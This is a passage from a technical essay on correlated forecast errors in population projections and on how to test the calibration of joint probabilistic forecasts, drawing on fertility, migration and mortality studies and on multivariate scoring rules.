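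The forecast range for a ratio depends on which assumptions the forecaster combines. The US Census Bureau's highest series combined high fertility and high immigration with low mortality, and its lowest series did the reverse. In the Bureau's 1992 projections for 2050, this gave a range of plus or minus 26 percent for the working-age population and 27 percent for people over 65, but only 3 percent for the ratio between them. If we treat each range as the same multiple of a standard deviation, and the percentage error in a ratio as roughly the difference between the two percentage errors, the 3 percent range is right only if the two errors have a correlation of about 0.99. Independent errors would give a range of about 37 percent. The Council found no sign that the Bureau had investigated this correlation.

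The actuaries of the US Social Security Administration instead combined high fertility and high immigration with high mortality. Their scenarios had a wide range for the ratio and a narrow one for total population. Neither agency's pair of scenarios could represent the uncertainty in both quantities. A set of sample paths can, because a user can calculate the ratio and the total population on every path.

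The UN Population Division has kept its high and low fertility scenarios alongside its intervals. The scenarios set fertility half a birth per woman above and below the mean path. They show what would happen to the population at those fertility levels, but not how likely those levels are.

### Correlated fertility errors between countries

The fertility model that Fosdick and Raftery started from forecasts births per woman in five-year steps. While a country's fertility is falling from a high level, the model subtracts an expected decline that depends on the current level. After the fall ends, forecast fertility moves slowly towards 2.1. Each forecast is then 2.1 plus 0.8859 times the country's deviation from 2.1 in the previous step, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1016. The model treats all errors as independent between countries.

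Fosdick and Raftery took the difference between each country's fertility and the model's expectation in each period, and divided this error by the model's standard deviation. Only 2,775 of about 19,000 pairs of countries had the maximum of eleven periods in common. Even with eleven periods, two countries whose errors are unrelated will have an estimated correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 about a third of the time.

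Among pairs in which both countries had fewer than three births per woman, 17 percent had a statistically significant correlation, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. Among pairs in which both had more than three, only 3 percent did. For low-fertility countries, the estimated correlation averaged 0.37 between countries in the same UN region and 0.09 between countries in different regions.

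So instead of estimating thousands of separate correlations, Fosdick and Raftery built each one from a few characteristics of the pair. They chose characteristics that hardly change, since otherwise they would have had to forecast those too. A pair's correlation is the sum of the entries that apply to it:

| | Both countries below 5 births per woman | At least one country at 5 or above |
|---|---|---|
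| Every pair | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Shared border | +0.26 | +0.06 |
| Common colonizer after 1945 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Same UN region | +0.09 | +0.02 |

France and Germany share a border and a UN region, so their correlation is 0.46. France and Spain share a border but belong to different UN regions, so their correlation is 0.37. France and Japan share neither, so their correlation is the baseline 0.11.

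The usual way to estimate such numbers is to choose the values that make the observed errors of all countries together most probable. This was difficult here because many candidate values imply sets of correlations that can't exist, and for those sets the joint probability of the errors is undefined. For example, if countries A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62.

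Fosdick and Raftery therefore used a pairwise likelihood, since any correlation from −1 to 1 is possible for two countries alone. They calculated how probable each pair's errors were under a given correlation and multiplied the results over all pairs and periods. They then chose the numbers in the table, including the threshold of five births, that maximized this product. The product is useful for choosing values, but it exaggerates how precisely the data determine them because it counts each country's errors many times.

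The correlations chosen this way could still be impossible to satisfy together. When they were, Fosdick and Raftery replaced them with a nearby set that was possible and rescaled it so that every country kept its original variance and forecast. The adjustment hardly changed the correlations when all countries had completed their fertility decline.

To test the method, they fitted the fertility model to data from 1950 to 1990 and forecast the 22 UN regions for the four five-year periods from 1990 to 2010. A region's fertility was the average of its countries, weighted by female population. The 88 regional outcomes fell inside the intervals this often:

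| Interval | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 84% |
| 95% | 89% | 94% |

Coverage improved at all three levels, but only a few outcomes account for the improvement. The wider 80 percent intervals contained 66 of the 88 outcomes instead of 60, and the 95 percent intervals contained 83 instead of 78. Neighbouring regions and successive periods also share errors, so these outcomes provide less evidence than 88 independent ones would.

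The test was also not entirely fair, because Fosdick and Raftery had estimated the correlations from data up to 2010, which included the years they were forecasting. They did not re-estimate them without those years because the data were already so limited. The method had too few parameters to fit the test years closely, but the size of the advantage is unknown. Even so, the 80 percent intervals were still too narrow, containing only 14 of the 22 outcomes in 2000–2005.

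The effect of correlation varies greatly between regions. If countries' errors are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of the regional average is σ² Σ *pᵢ*², where *pᵢ* is country *i*'s share of the region's women. This sum is smallest when all shares are equal, because errors then cancel most. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the paper's results agree with the formula.) In Northern America, about 90 percent of women live in the United States, so correlation has little effect because errors would cancel little even if they were independent.

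Once all countries have completed their fertility decline, correlation increases the variance one period ahead by 10 percent in Northern America. In Eastern Africa, which has 18 countries, none with more than 26 percent of the region's women, the variance triples and the 95 percent interval widens from 0.14 to 0.25 births per woman. In the 1990–2010 test, however, the intervals for Eastern Africa hardly changed, because few of its countries had fewer than five births per woman then.

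Other estimates for fertility are of similar size. A 2004 study of 18 European countries, which Fosdick and Raftery cite, found an average correlation of 0.33 between forecast errors. In 2001, IIASA's forecasters assumed a correlation of 0.7 between whole world regions, which Fosdick and Raftery point out had no empirical justification. For 13 equal regions, a correlation of 0.7 makes the interval for the world about twice as wide as 0.1 does.

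In 2013, before COVID-19, Raftery and colleagues found no evidence that their life expectancy model's errors were correlated between countries, which helps explain why the UN adds no such correlation to its projections.

### Migration and negative correlations

Treating countries as independent can make the forecast interval for a region's migration too wide. In *Estimating Large Correlation Matrices for International Migration*, Azose and Raftery (2016) started from a model whose intervals for single countries were well calibrated and added correlations between 191 countries, using data from twelve five-year periods.

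With so few periods, a single eventful one can create spurious correlations. Between 1990 and 1995, many people left Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the same years, the end of apartheid changed migration in southern Africa. South Africa received many more people, and Zimbabwe and Zambia began to lose people. The standard estimates therefore show strong correlations between the Baltic and southern African countries, although the two upheavals only happened to coincide.

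Azose and Raftery dealt with this by pulling the correlations of distant pairs towards zero. They did not adjust a pair if the countries shared a border, a UN region or a current colonial relationship, or if their most important cities were less than 3,000 km apart. About 15 percent of pairs met at least one of these conditions. Many correlations between distant countries remained large after the adjustment, so the method only reduces the problem.

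Unlike in the fertility model, correlations between neighbours could be negative, as they should be when people move from one to the other. As a result, the interval narrowed for migration to and from Africa as a whole, where negative correlations dominated, and widened for Europe, where positive ones dominated. It changed little for the other continents.

For their test, Azose and Raftery estimated everything, including the correlations, from data up to 1995 and forecast 1995 to 2010. They used a score that penalises forecasts for being far from the outcome or unnecessarily wide. The score improved by 10 percent for Africa and 4 percent for Europe. In Eastern and Western Africa, the actual migration rates stayed inside the narrower intervals. In Northern and Western Europe, the old 80 percent intervals had missed or nearly missed some outcomes. This is a cleaner test than the one for fertility,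 but three periods per continent are too few to show that the forecasts are well calibrated.

The study also gives a real example of correlated series with almost uncorrelated forecast errors. Net migration rates in Mexico and the United States have a correlation of −0.56, since so many Mexicans moved to the United States. The correlation between the forecast errors is only −0.07, because the model's forecasts already account for most of this movement.

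### Regions within a country

Correlation is stronger within countries, where regions share a government, an economy and often a language. Ševčíková, Raftery and Gerland (2018), in *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates*, tested several ways of forecasting fertility in 1,092 regions of 47 countries. One method treated regions the way the UN model treats countries, with independent errors. A second version added correlations estimated from the regions' past errors.

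Another method started with the simulated national paths from the UN model. It multiplied each national path by a factor for each region, which started at the region's current ratio to the national level and drifted slowly towards 1. All regions on the same simulated path therefore shared the country's rises and falls, and the forecasters did not have to estimate a correlation for each pair of regions.

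They fitted the models to data up to 1995, forecast the next 15 years, and checked both the single regions and the average over each country's regions:

| Share of outcomes inside 95% intervals, 1995–2010 | Single regions | Country averages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regions | 89.8% | 50.4% |
| Added correlations | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| Scaled national paths | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The independent version looks acceptable if you check only single regions, but its intervals for country averages miss half of the outcomes. The countries had 23 regions on average, and with that many equal regions, an average correlation of only about 0.2 reduces coverage from 90 percent to about 50 percent.

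Ševčíková and colleagues concluded that even the added correlations did not make regions in the same country similar enough. Simulated paths for the regions of Sweden, for example, did not follow the national path as closely as the regions had in the past. The coverage figures alone are weaker evidence for this, because the intervals for single regions were also too narrow, with coverage of 90.1 percent. That could explain most of the shortfall in coverage for the country averages.

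The scaled paths had the best coverage, but their advantage is not due to correlation alone, since they also improved the intervals for single regions. An even simpler version, in which each region's factor never changed, also covered 95.6 percent of the country averages. However, it makes the regions of a country perfectly correlated, which rules out one region overtaking another, and that does happen.

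In a longer test, from 1990 to 2010, the scaled paths covered only 84.8 percent of outcomes for single regions and 87.2 percent for country averages. All the methods overpredicted fertility on average. More correlation would have widened the intervals for the country averages but could not have corrected the forecasts for single regions.

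## How to test the calibration of a joint forecast

Checking each series alone can't reveal a missing correlation, because such a check uses only the marginal forecasts. Suppose the forecast errors of two series are standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, but the forecaster treats them as independent. The 80 percent interval for each series extends 1.28 on either side of the central forecast and contains 80 percent of outcomes. A forecaster who knew the correlation would publish the same two intervals.

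### Totals, gaps and averages

The simplest remedy is to check the coverage of intervals for a quantity that combines several series or years. In the example, the first forecaster's 80 percent interval for the sum of the two series is too narrow and contains 66 percent of outcomes, while the interval for the gap between them is too wide and contains 99.6 percent.

Checking coverage for both the sum and the gap helps to identify the cause of miscalibration. If the intervals for the single series were too narrow, coverage would be too low for both. An equal bias in both series would lower coverage for the sum but not for the gap. Low coverage for the sum and high coverage for the gap suggest a missing positive correlation between the series.

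A forecaster can test whether a joint forecast captures correlation over time by checking interval coverage for the average over several years and for the change from one year to the next. If yearly errors follow an AR(1) model with φ = 0.7 but the forecast treats them as independent, the 80 percent interval for a ten-year average contains 47 percent of outcomes, and the 80 percent interval for the yearly change contains 98 percent.

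Correlations between the series affect the uncertainty of their total only through their average, so a forecast that assigns strong correlations to the wrong pairs can still pass a test on the total. Testing totals for smaller groups and gaps between particular countries can reveal this error. Laajil and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of the series that vary most, and show that checking these sums can reveal errors that checks on single series miss.

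### Multivariate rank histograms

A rank histogram tests a whole distribution instead of one interval. Suppose a forecast consists of 19 sample paths. For one series on one date, the forecaster sorts the 19 simulated values together with the actual outcome and notes the outcome's rank, from 1 to 20. If the forecast is calibrated, every rank is equally likely, so a histogram of the ranks from many forecasts is roughly flat. The histogram is U-shaped if the forecasts are too narrow, humped if too wide and sloping if biased.

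To rank whole paths, the forecaster first needs a rule that turns each path into a single number. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, proposed the first two rules below and compared them with two older ones:

| Rule | Number given to each path | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | Its rank on each date, averaged over the dates | Errors at short and long time gaps can cancel |
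| Band depth | How close it is to the middle of the other paths, averaged over the dates | Doesn't show the direction of a bias |
| Minimum spanning tree | Length of the shortest network joining all the other paths | Says little about the type of error |
| Multivariate rank | Number of paths that are no higher than it on any date | Fails with many dates |

A forecast that leaves out autocorrelation produces a U-shaped average-rank histogram. On a simulated path with independent errors, high and low ranks cancel, so the path's average rank is close to the middle. A real outcome that stays high for years ranks high on every date, so its average rank is higher than that of nearly every simulated path.

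In one experiment, the outcomes covered five dates and had a correlation of 0.72 between consecutive dates, while the forecasts assumed 0.61. All four rules detected the error, but over 10,000 repetitions. Under the average-rank rule, the variance of the outcome's rank was 37, compared with 33 for a flat histogram. A difference this small needs roughly 250 independent outcomes to reach twice its standard error.

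At 15 dates, the multivariate rank failed to detect forecasts with half or twice the correct standard deviation, and its histogram looked almost flat. Most paths cross, so few are lower than another path on every date, and many tie for the lowest rank. The other rules also missed some errors. The average-rank histogram was flat when the true correlation oscillated around the assumed one as the time gap grew. The spanning-tree histogram was almost flat when the true correlation lasted much longer than assumed.

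Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also tested real temperature forecasts for Berlin, with 12 forecast times up to three days ahead on 823 days. They first corrected the forecasts until each forecast time was nearly calibrated on its own. The average-rank histogram was U-shaped when they drew the errors for the 12 times independently, but close to flat when they drew them from a joint normal distribution with correlations estimated from past errors.

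*Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025) points out that a correct joint forecast gives a flat histogram under any rule. But a flat histogram under one rule doesn't show that the forecast is correct, because each rule can detect only some errors. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) therefore uses four histograms, including one specifically to test dependence.

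### Bands for whole paths

An 80 percent simultaneous band is a region that the whole future path has an 80 percent probability of staying inside. It is wider than a band made from separate 80 percent intervals for each year. To build one from sample paths, the forecaster finds each path's largest deviation from the central forecast, measuring each year's deviation in that year's standard deviations. If 80 percent of the paths have a largest deviation below *c*, the band extends *c* standard deviations either side of the central forecast in every year. To test calibration, the forecaster counts how many past outcomes stayed inside such a band throughout.

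If the forecaster wrongly assumes independence, the band is too wide. For ten years of independent normal errors, *c* is 2.29, because each year's value must have a 97.8 percent chance of falling inside the band for the whole path to have an 80 percent chance. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the whole path also has a 97.8 percent chance of staying inside. The test is much weaker for a few series with imperfect correlation. For the two series with a correlation of 0.8, an 80 percent band calculated under independence contains both outcomes 84 percent of the time.

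The result also doesn't show the sign of the missing correlation, since a correlation of −0.8 would give the same 84 percent. Correct coverage doesn't prove that the forecast is right either, because intervals that are too narrow for single years can compensate for the missing correlation. The forecaster should therefore check the single years first. Each forecast provides only one hit or miss, however many countries and years the band includes.

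### The energy score and the variogram score

Coverage and rank histograms do not measure sharpness. A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number for each forecast and outcome, and here a lower number is better. A rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

The standard rule for a single series is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The energy score extends it to several series or dates:

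energy score = E‖*X* − *y*‖ − ½ E‖*X* − *X′*‖.

Here *y* is the list of actual values, *X* and *X′* are two independent draws from the joint forecast, E is the average over such draws, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance. The first term penalises a forecast for being far from the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, so that a forecaster gains nothing on average by understating the uncertainty. For a single value, the formula gives the CRPS. The energy score is strictly proper, so with unlimited data it would detect any error.

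The variogram score looks at differences between pairs of values:

variogram score = Σ *wᵢⱼ* (|*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*|ᵖ − E|*Xᵢ* − *Xⱼ*|ᵖ)².

The sum runs over all pairs of series or dates. The user chooses the order *p*, usually 0.5, 1 or 2, and the weights *wᵢⱼ*, which Perez-Diaz and colleagues note can emphasise correlation over short or long periods. The score is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a forecast of life expectancy that is two years too low for every country gets the same variogram score as one without that error, because the differences between countries are the same.

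For the two series with a correlation of 0.8, the squared difference has a mean of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 and a variance of 0.32. The independent forecast gives a mean of 2. With *p* = 2 and the pair counted once, the expected score is the variance plus the squared error in the mean, which is 0.32 + (2 − 0.4)² = 2.88 for the independent forecast and 0.32 for the correct one.

The expected values of several scores for this example are:

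| Score | Independent forecast | Correct forecast |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, each series | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Energy score | 0.868 | 0.843 |
| Variogram score, order 2 | 2.88 | 0.32 |
| Variogram score, order 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| CRPS of the sum | 1.090 | 1.070 |

Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest that a good CRPS with a poor energy score indicates wrong correlation over time. That pattern can be hard to see, since the independent forecast's energy score is only 3 percent worse here. Similarly, Choi and colleagues found on real data that adding correlation between series improved a variogram score by nearly 5 percent but the energy score by only 0.02 percent.

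### Scoring only the sum

*High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes* (2019) introduced a shortcut called CRPS-sum, which became popular in machine learning. It adds up the series on each sample path, adds up the actual values, and calculates the ordinary CRPS for the total. This is a sensible test for someone who needs only the total, but it measures little else about the joint forecast.

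Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, tested CRPS-sum on daily exchange rates for eight countries. They compared GP-Copula, a leading neural model, with a dummy forecast that gave every currency the average of the eight latest rates plus a little random noise. Eight times the average equals the sum of the latest rates, so the dummy's total was nearly right even though its forecasts for individual currencies were far off. The dummy had a CRPS-sum of 0.0049 and the neural model 0.0070 (lower is better), but the dummy's CRPS for individual currencies was 48 times the neural model's.

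A second dummy forecast, which repeated each currency's latest rate, scored better than the neural model on CRPS-sum, CRPS and the energy score. So the neural model also forecast these data poorly, and its worse result on CRPS-sum was not due only to flaws in that score.

Koochali and colleagues also found that CRPS-sum hardly changes with the assumed correlation when the true correlation is positive. In the example, ignoring a correlation of 0.8 makes the score 2 percent worse, while ignoring one of −0.8 would make it 23 percent worse. Errors in death rates are usually positively correlated across countries, so this weakness matters for mortality forecasts.

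### How often scores detect missing correlation

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, point out that these percentage changes can mislead, because the difference between two forecasts' scores should be compared with its random variation. Using 512 outcomes for two normally distributed series, they repeated an experiment that had given the energy score a bad reputation. When the true correlation was 0, a forecast that assumed 0.4 had a worse energy score than the correct forecast by about four standard errors. With the variogram score of order 1, the difference was equally clear only when the assumed correlation reached 0.6.

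This is a fair defence of the energy score, but few mortality forecasters have 512 independent outcomes. The number of standard errors grows with the square root of the number of outcomes, so four standard errors with 512 outcomes would be only about one with 30.

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, studied the case of 30 outcomes directly, with 19 types of forecast error. They set the size of each error so that the logarithmic score would detect it 80 percent of the time. That score is the most powerful detector, but it needs the forecast's full probability density, which many models don't supply. For four of the errors, the other scores had these detection rates, averaged over different numbers of variables, with the most favourable number of sample paths for each:

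| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 77% | 83% | 10% | 38% |
| All standard deviations too small | 45% | 61% | 78% | 31% |
| Positive correlation left out | 8% | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| False positive correlation added | 8% | 18% | 11% | 29% |

The tests had a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and the CRPS detected wrong correlations only slightly more often than that, as expected. The energy and variogram scores missed a left-out correlation about three times out of four. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's means, variances and correlations, did better, partly because the data were normally distributed. It requires more sample paths than there are values to forecast, or over 1,200 paths for forty countries and thirty years.

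Large errors are easier to find. Marcotte and colleagues fitted a model to solar power data, treated it as the truth, and removed all its correlations. The energy and variogram scores detected the change every time, again with 30 outcomes. But when they added a small constant to every value, the variogram score did no better than chance, while the CRPS always detected the error. It therefore makes sense to report both, as Baron and colleagues do, using the CRPS to test the marginal forecasts and the variogram score to test the correlation.

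The best order for the variogram score depends on how common extreme values are. In the example with two normal series, the independent forecast beats the correct one on a single outcome 8 percent of the time with order 2 and 29 percent with order 0.5. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* by Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) reports the opposite ranking for models fitted to exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices. When one of the models was treated as the truth, a wrong model scored better than the true one in 50 to 54 percent of cases with order 2 and in 31 to 32 percent with order 0.5. The energy score and the variogram score of order 1 were in between, at 39 to 42 percent. Order 2 squares differences that are already squared, so a few extreme days can dominate the average. Mortality data that include pandemics or wars have the same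 problem, so order 0.5 is safer for them.

Another test is to compare these scores before and after removing the forecast's correlations while keeping its marginals fixed, as in the DeepAR shuffling test. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) removes the correlations by setting them all to zero. If the variogram score becomes clearly worse, the correlations were improving the forecast. If it hardly changes, the correlations may be useless, or there may be too few outcomes to detect their benefit.

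### The effective number of checks

Correlated errors also make calibration itself harder to test. If an 80 percent interval is right and *n* checks are independent, the observed coverage has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/*n*). With 88 checks, that is 4.3 percentage points. Correlation between errors doesn't change the expected coverage, but hits and misses then come in clusters, so the observed coverage varies more. If the average correlation between hits is *r*, the *n* checks provide as much information as

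*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. A value of *r* as small as 0.022 reduces 88 checks to an effective 30, and the standard error rises to 7.3 points.

The 88 checks in the fertility test by Fosdick and Raftery came from 22 regions, each forecast from 1990 for four successive periods. If a region's errors accumulate as in a random walk, its four checks carry about as much information as two independent ones. The effective number of checks is then about 43 if the regions are unrelated, and any correlation between regions lowers it further. An effective number of 30 is therefore a plausible guess.

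With independent errors between countries, coverage was 68 percent instead of 80. If all 88 checks were independent, a correct forecast would miss by at least this much in either direction less than 1 percent of the time. If the checks were equivalent to only 30 independent ones, it would do so about 11 percent of the time. The result is a good reason to suspect that the intervals were too narrow, but it doesn't prove it.

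The 68 percent figure could result from missing correlation, biased forecasts, or overconfidence about single countries. Missing correlation is the most likely cause because the intervals for single countries had roughly the right coverage.

The rise in coverage to 75 percent after Fosdick and Raftery added correlations is limited evidence that the correlations are right. The new intervals were wider and had nearly the same centres, so they could hardly have contained fewer outcomes. The observed 75 percent is also compatible with a true coverage of either 70 or 80 percent. Intervals for the gaps between neighbouring countries would test the correlations more directly, because adding positive correlation makes those intervals narrower. If the correlations were too strong, these intervals would contain too few outcomes.

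A forecaster with sample paths can treat each path as the real outcome and count how many of the 88 intervals contain its values. The spread of these counts shows how much coverage would vary if the joint forecast, including its correlations, were right, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess the effective number of checks. If very few paths have coverage as low as the real outcomes did, something in the joint forecast is probably wrong.

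Testing against more outcomes would help most, and some fields already have many unused ones. Marcotte and colleagues found that researchers typically test models on a popular electricity dataset with only 7 forecasts, although it covers 5,790 points in time. Mortality forecasters lack these extra outcomes, because ninety years of data contain only three separate thirty-year averages. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues warn that overlapping forecasts complicate formal tests.

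## When related series improve the forecast of a single series

An insurer that needs only the life expectancy of Hungarian men in 2050 can usually leave other countries out of the model. Correlation between Hungary's and Austria's errors in the same year changes the forecast of the two countries' total or the gap between them, but not the interval for Hungary. If Austria's past values help to forecast Hungary, a model without them gives wider intervals than necessary. Those intervals can still be calibrated, because the forecaster estimates their width from the errors of the smaller model. Adding countries also means estimating more parameters from the same short history, which can make the forecast worse.

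### The cost of leaving out a useful series

Suppose that series *x* depends on its own previous value and on the previous value of *y*:

*x*(*t*) = 0.5*x*(*t* − 1) + 0.5*y*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*).

Both *y* and *e* are normally distributed noise with variance 1, independent of each other and from year to year. A forecaster who observes both series can predict everything except *e*, so the 95 percent interval for next year extends 1.96 either side of the forecast. A forecaster who observes only *x* cannot predict 0.5*y*(*t* − 1) either, which has variance 0.25. The error variance is therefore 1.25, and the interval extends 1.96 × √1.25 = 2.19 either side. This interval is 12 percent wider and still contains 95 percent of outcomes.

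That 95 percent is an average over all values of *y*. In years when the previous *y* was 0, the wider interval contains 97 percent of outcomes. When the previous *y* was 2, the forecast is one unit too low on average and the interval contains only 88 percent. Only someone who observes *y* can tell these years apart.

The benefit of knowing *y* also fades quickly in this example, because nobody can forecast its future values. Without *y*, the interval is 2 percent too wide two years ahead and 0.5 percent too wide three years ahead. A series that changes slowly would help for longer.

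The smaller model stays calibrated only under certain conditions:

- The forecaster must estimate the error variance from the smaller model. Using the larger model's variance of 1 would reduce coverage to 92 percent.
- The past must resemble the future. If the standard deviation of *y* doubles, coverage for the model without *y* falls to 88 percent, while the model with *y* still covers 95 percent one year ahead.
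- The missing part must not persist from year to year, or the model needs more past values of *x* to make up for it. If *y* has an autocorrelation of 0.8, an AR(1) model fitted to *x* alone still gives correct intervals for next year, but its 95 percent intervals for long-run averages contain only about 92 percent of outcomes.
- The interval must have the right shape. Here the errors are normal, but a forecaster can also take the limits from the distribution of past errors.

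The same argument holds for other kinds of information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states that a prediction is calibrated if and only if it equals the expected outcome given some set of information, which can leave out a great deal. In *The role of the information set for forecasting*, Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove that forecasters who use their information correctly get a better expected score when they have more of it, unless the extra information leaves the forecast unchanged. They add that extra information should not be expected to move coverage systematically closer to its stated level, because coverage was already correct.

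In one simulation, a stock's volatility changed over time, and the task was to forecast the loss the stock exceeds on 1 percent of days. Using recent returns instead of only the long-run distribution reduced the average loss beyond the threshold by 31 percent one day ahead. For losses over 66 days, the reduction was 2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

These results assume that the forecaster uses the information correctly. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) points out that forecasters often have to choose between using more information and avoiding the risk of miscalibration. But a model of a single series can be wrong too. In the regional fertility test by Ševčíková and colleagues, using the national paths improved even the intervals for single regions.

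### Granger causality

Econometricians say that *y* "Granger-causes" *x* if past values of *y* improve a forecast of *x* that already uses the past of *x*. Clive Granger proposed this definition in 1969. The usual test fits two regressions for *x*, one with past values of *y* and one without, and checks whether including them reduces the errors by more than chance would explain. In the example above, *y* Granger-causes *x* because its past values reduce the error variance from 1.25 to 1.

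A lagged cross-correlation between two series does not guarantee that one will improve the forecast of the other. If two countries each follow an AR(1) model with φ = 0.7, and their yearly shocks have a correlation of 0.8, one country's value this year has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 with the other's next year. Yet neither Granger-causes the other, because each country's own latest value already contains everything useful for its forecast. More generally, Holzmann and Eulert show that an extra series adds nothing to the forecast distribution exactly when it is independent of the outcome, given the information already in use.

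Granger causality doesn't show that one series causes the other in the ordinary sense. If an influenza wave reaches Spain two weeks before France, weekly deaths in Spain help forecast deaths in France, even if the virus came to both countries from elsewhere.

### When a neighbour publishes first

Same-time correlation can improve the forecast for a single country if a neighbour's figures for that year are already available. If Sweden publishes its death rates before Norway does, the forecaster knows the error in the Swedish forecast and can adjust the Norwegian one. If the two forecast errors have a correlation of ρ, the adjustment multiplies the standard deviation of the Norwegian error by √(1 − ρ²). This is a reduction of 40 percent when the correlation is 0.8, but only 1 percent when it is 0.15.

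Riebler, Held and Rue (2012), in *Estimation and Extrapolation of Time Trends in Registry Data*, tested this on the death rates of Danish, Norwegian and Swedish women from 1900 to 1999. They removed half a century of data for one country and predicted it from the rest, including the other two countries' complete data. Their model has effects for age, calendar period and year of birth, plus leftover variation, all correlated between countries. They compared it with a similar model for one country alone and with a Lee–Carter model, the standard mortality model mentioned earlier. The table gives the percentage of outcomes inside the 95 percent intervals:

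| Missing data | Lee–Carter, one country | Age-period-cohort, one country | Age-period-cohort, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1900–1949 | 19 | 66 | 70 |
| Denmark, 1900–1949 | 24 | 58 | 96 |
| Sweden, 1900–1949 | 11 | 64 | 99 |
| Norway, 1950–1999 | 91 | 96 | 78 |
| Denmark, 1950–1999 | 66 | 95 | 99 |
| Sweden, 1950–1999 | 70 | 97 | 95 |

The correlated model had the best overall score in every case except Norway after 1950, where the correlations between countries' period and birth-year effects were weaker. It also reproduced the 1918 influenza pandemic, which no single-country model could have predicted, because the pandemic was visible in the neighbouring countries' data. A forecast for 2050 can't use neighbours' data in this way, because no country has data for 2050 yet. Riebler and colleagues recommend the method for filling gaps in data and for short-term forecasts when some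 countries have already reported theirs.

### Zellner's result on joint estimation

Correlated errors could also matter earlier, when the forecaster estimates the model. In 1962, Arnold Zellner studied regressions that look separate but have correlated errors, which he called seemingly unrelated regressions. Estimating them together can give more precise coefficients than estimating each alone, because the error in one equation provides information about the error in another.

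Zellner also showed that the two methods give identical coefficients if every equation has the same regressors (the variables on the right-hand side). This is true of an unrestricted vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts each country from the past values of all countries. Adding the residuals from Austria's equation to Hungary's equation as an extra regressor shows why. Ordinary least squares makes Austria's residuals uncorrelated with Austria's regressors, which are also Hungary's, so the extra variable leaves Hungary's coefficients unchanged.

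Let *X* be the table of past values, with one row per year, and *Y* the values to forecast, with one column per country. Pollock's *Seemingly Unrelated Regressions* proves that the matrix of error correlations cancels out of the joint estimate, leaving (*X*′*X*)⁻¹*X*′*Y*, the formula for estimating each equation separately. A forecaster who needs only Hungary can therefore estimate Hungary's equation without estimating the other countries' equations.

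The result no longer holds if each country's equation contains only its own past. For two AR(1) models with the same φ, joint estimation reduces the variance of each estimated φ in long series by 39 percent if the shocks have a correlation of 0.8, and by 1 percent if the correlation is 0.1. Even the larger reduction usually has little effect on the forecast interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from future shocks rather than from estimating φ.

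### Sharing parameters between series

Related series can also improve a forecast even when their errors are uncorrelated. A global model uses the same parameters for every series and estimates them from all the data. The fertility model that Fosdick and Raftery started from does this for countries that have completed their fertility decline, and it treats their errors as independent.

A hierarchical model gives each country its own parameter and pulls it towards the group average. Suppose a country's life expectancy has risen by 0.26 years annually over thirty years, compared with 0.20 in the group. If yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.2, the country's average has a standard error of 0.2/√30 = 0.037. If the true rates differ between countries with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best estimate puts a weight of

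0.03² / (0.03² + 0.037²) ≈ 0.40

on the country's own average and 0.60 on the group's, which gives 0.224. The less data a country has, the more its estimate relies on the others.

Treating errors as independent makes a shared parameter look too precise. If forty countries have the same true rate of increase, sixty years of data and a correlation of 0.1 between yearly shocks, the standard error of the shared rate is 0.009 years, but a forecaster who assumes independence calculates 0.004. The forecast interval for a single country thirty years ahead is still only about 2 percent too narrow, because the country's own future shocks account for nearly all of the uncertainty.

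### Too many coefficients for the data

A VAR for forty populations with a one-year lag has forty coefficients in each of its forty equations, or 1,600 in total. The errors add 40 variances and 780 correlations, for a total of 2,420 parameters before counting intercepts. Sixty years of data provide only 2,400 observations.

The shortage also affects a forecaster who needs only one equation. Sixty years contain 59 pairs of consecutive years, from which the forecaster has to estimate an intercept and forty coefficients. If the other 39 countries are useless for the forecast and the data are normally distributed, estimating their coefficients anyway increases the standard deviation of the forecast error by about 80 percent compared with using only the country's own past. Leaving out a useful series in the earlier example increased it by 12 percent.

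The forecast intervals can also be too narrow. A model with this many coefficients fits the past too closely, so its residuals are much smaller than its future errors. If the forecaster computes a 95 percent interval from the standard deviation of the residuals without correction, the interval contains fewer than half of the outcomes.

Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling coefficients towards zero unless the data strongly support them. Instead of minimising only the sum of squared errors, the forecaster minimises

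sum of squared errors + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients).

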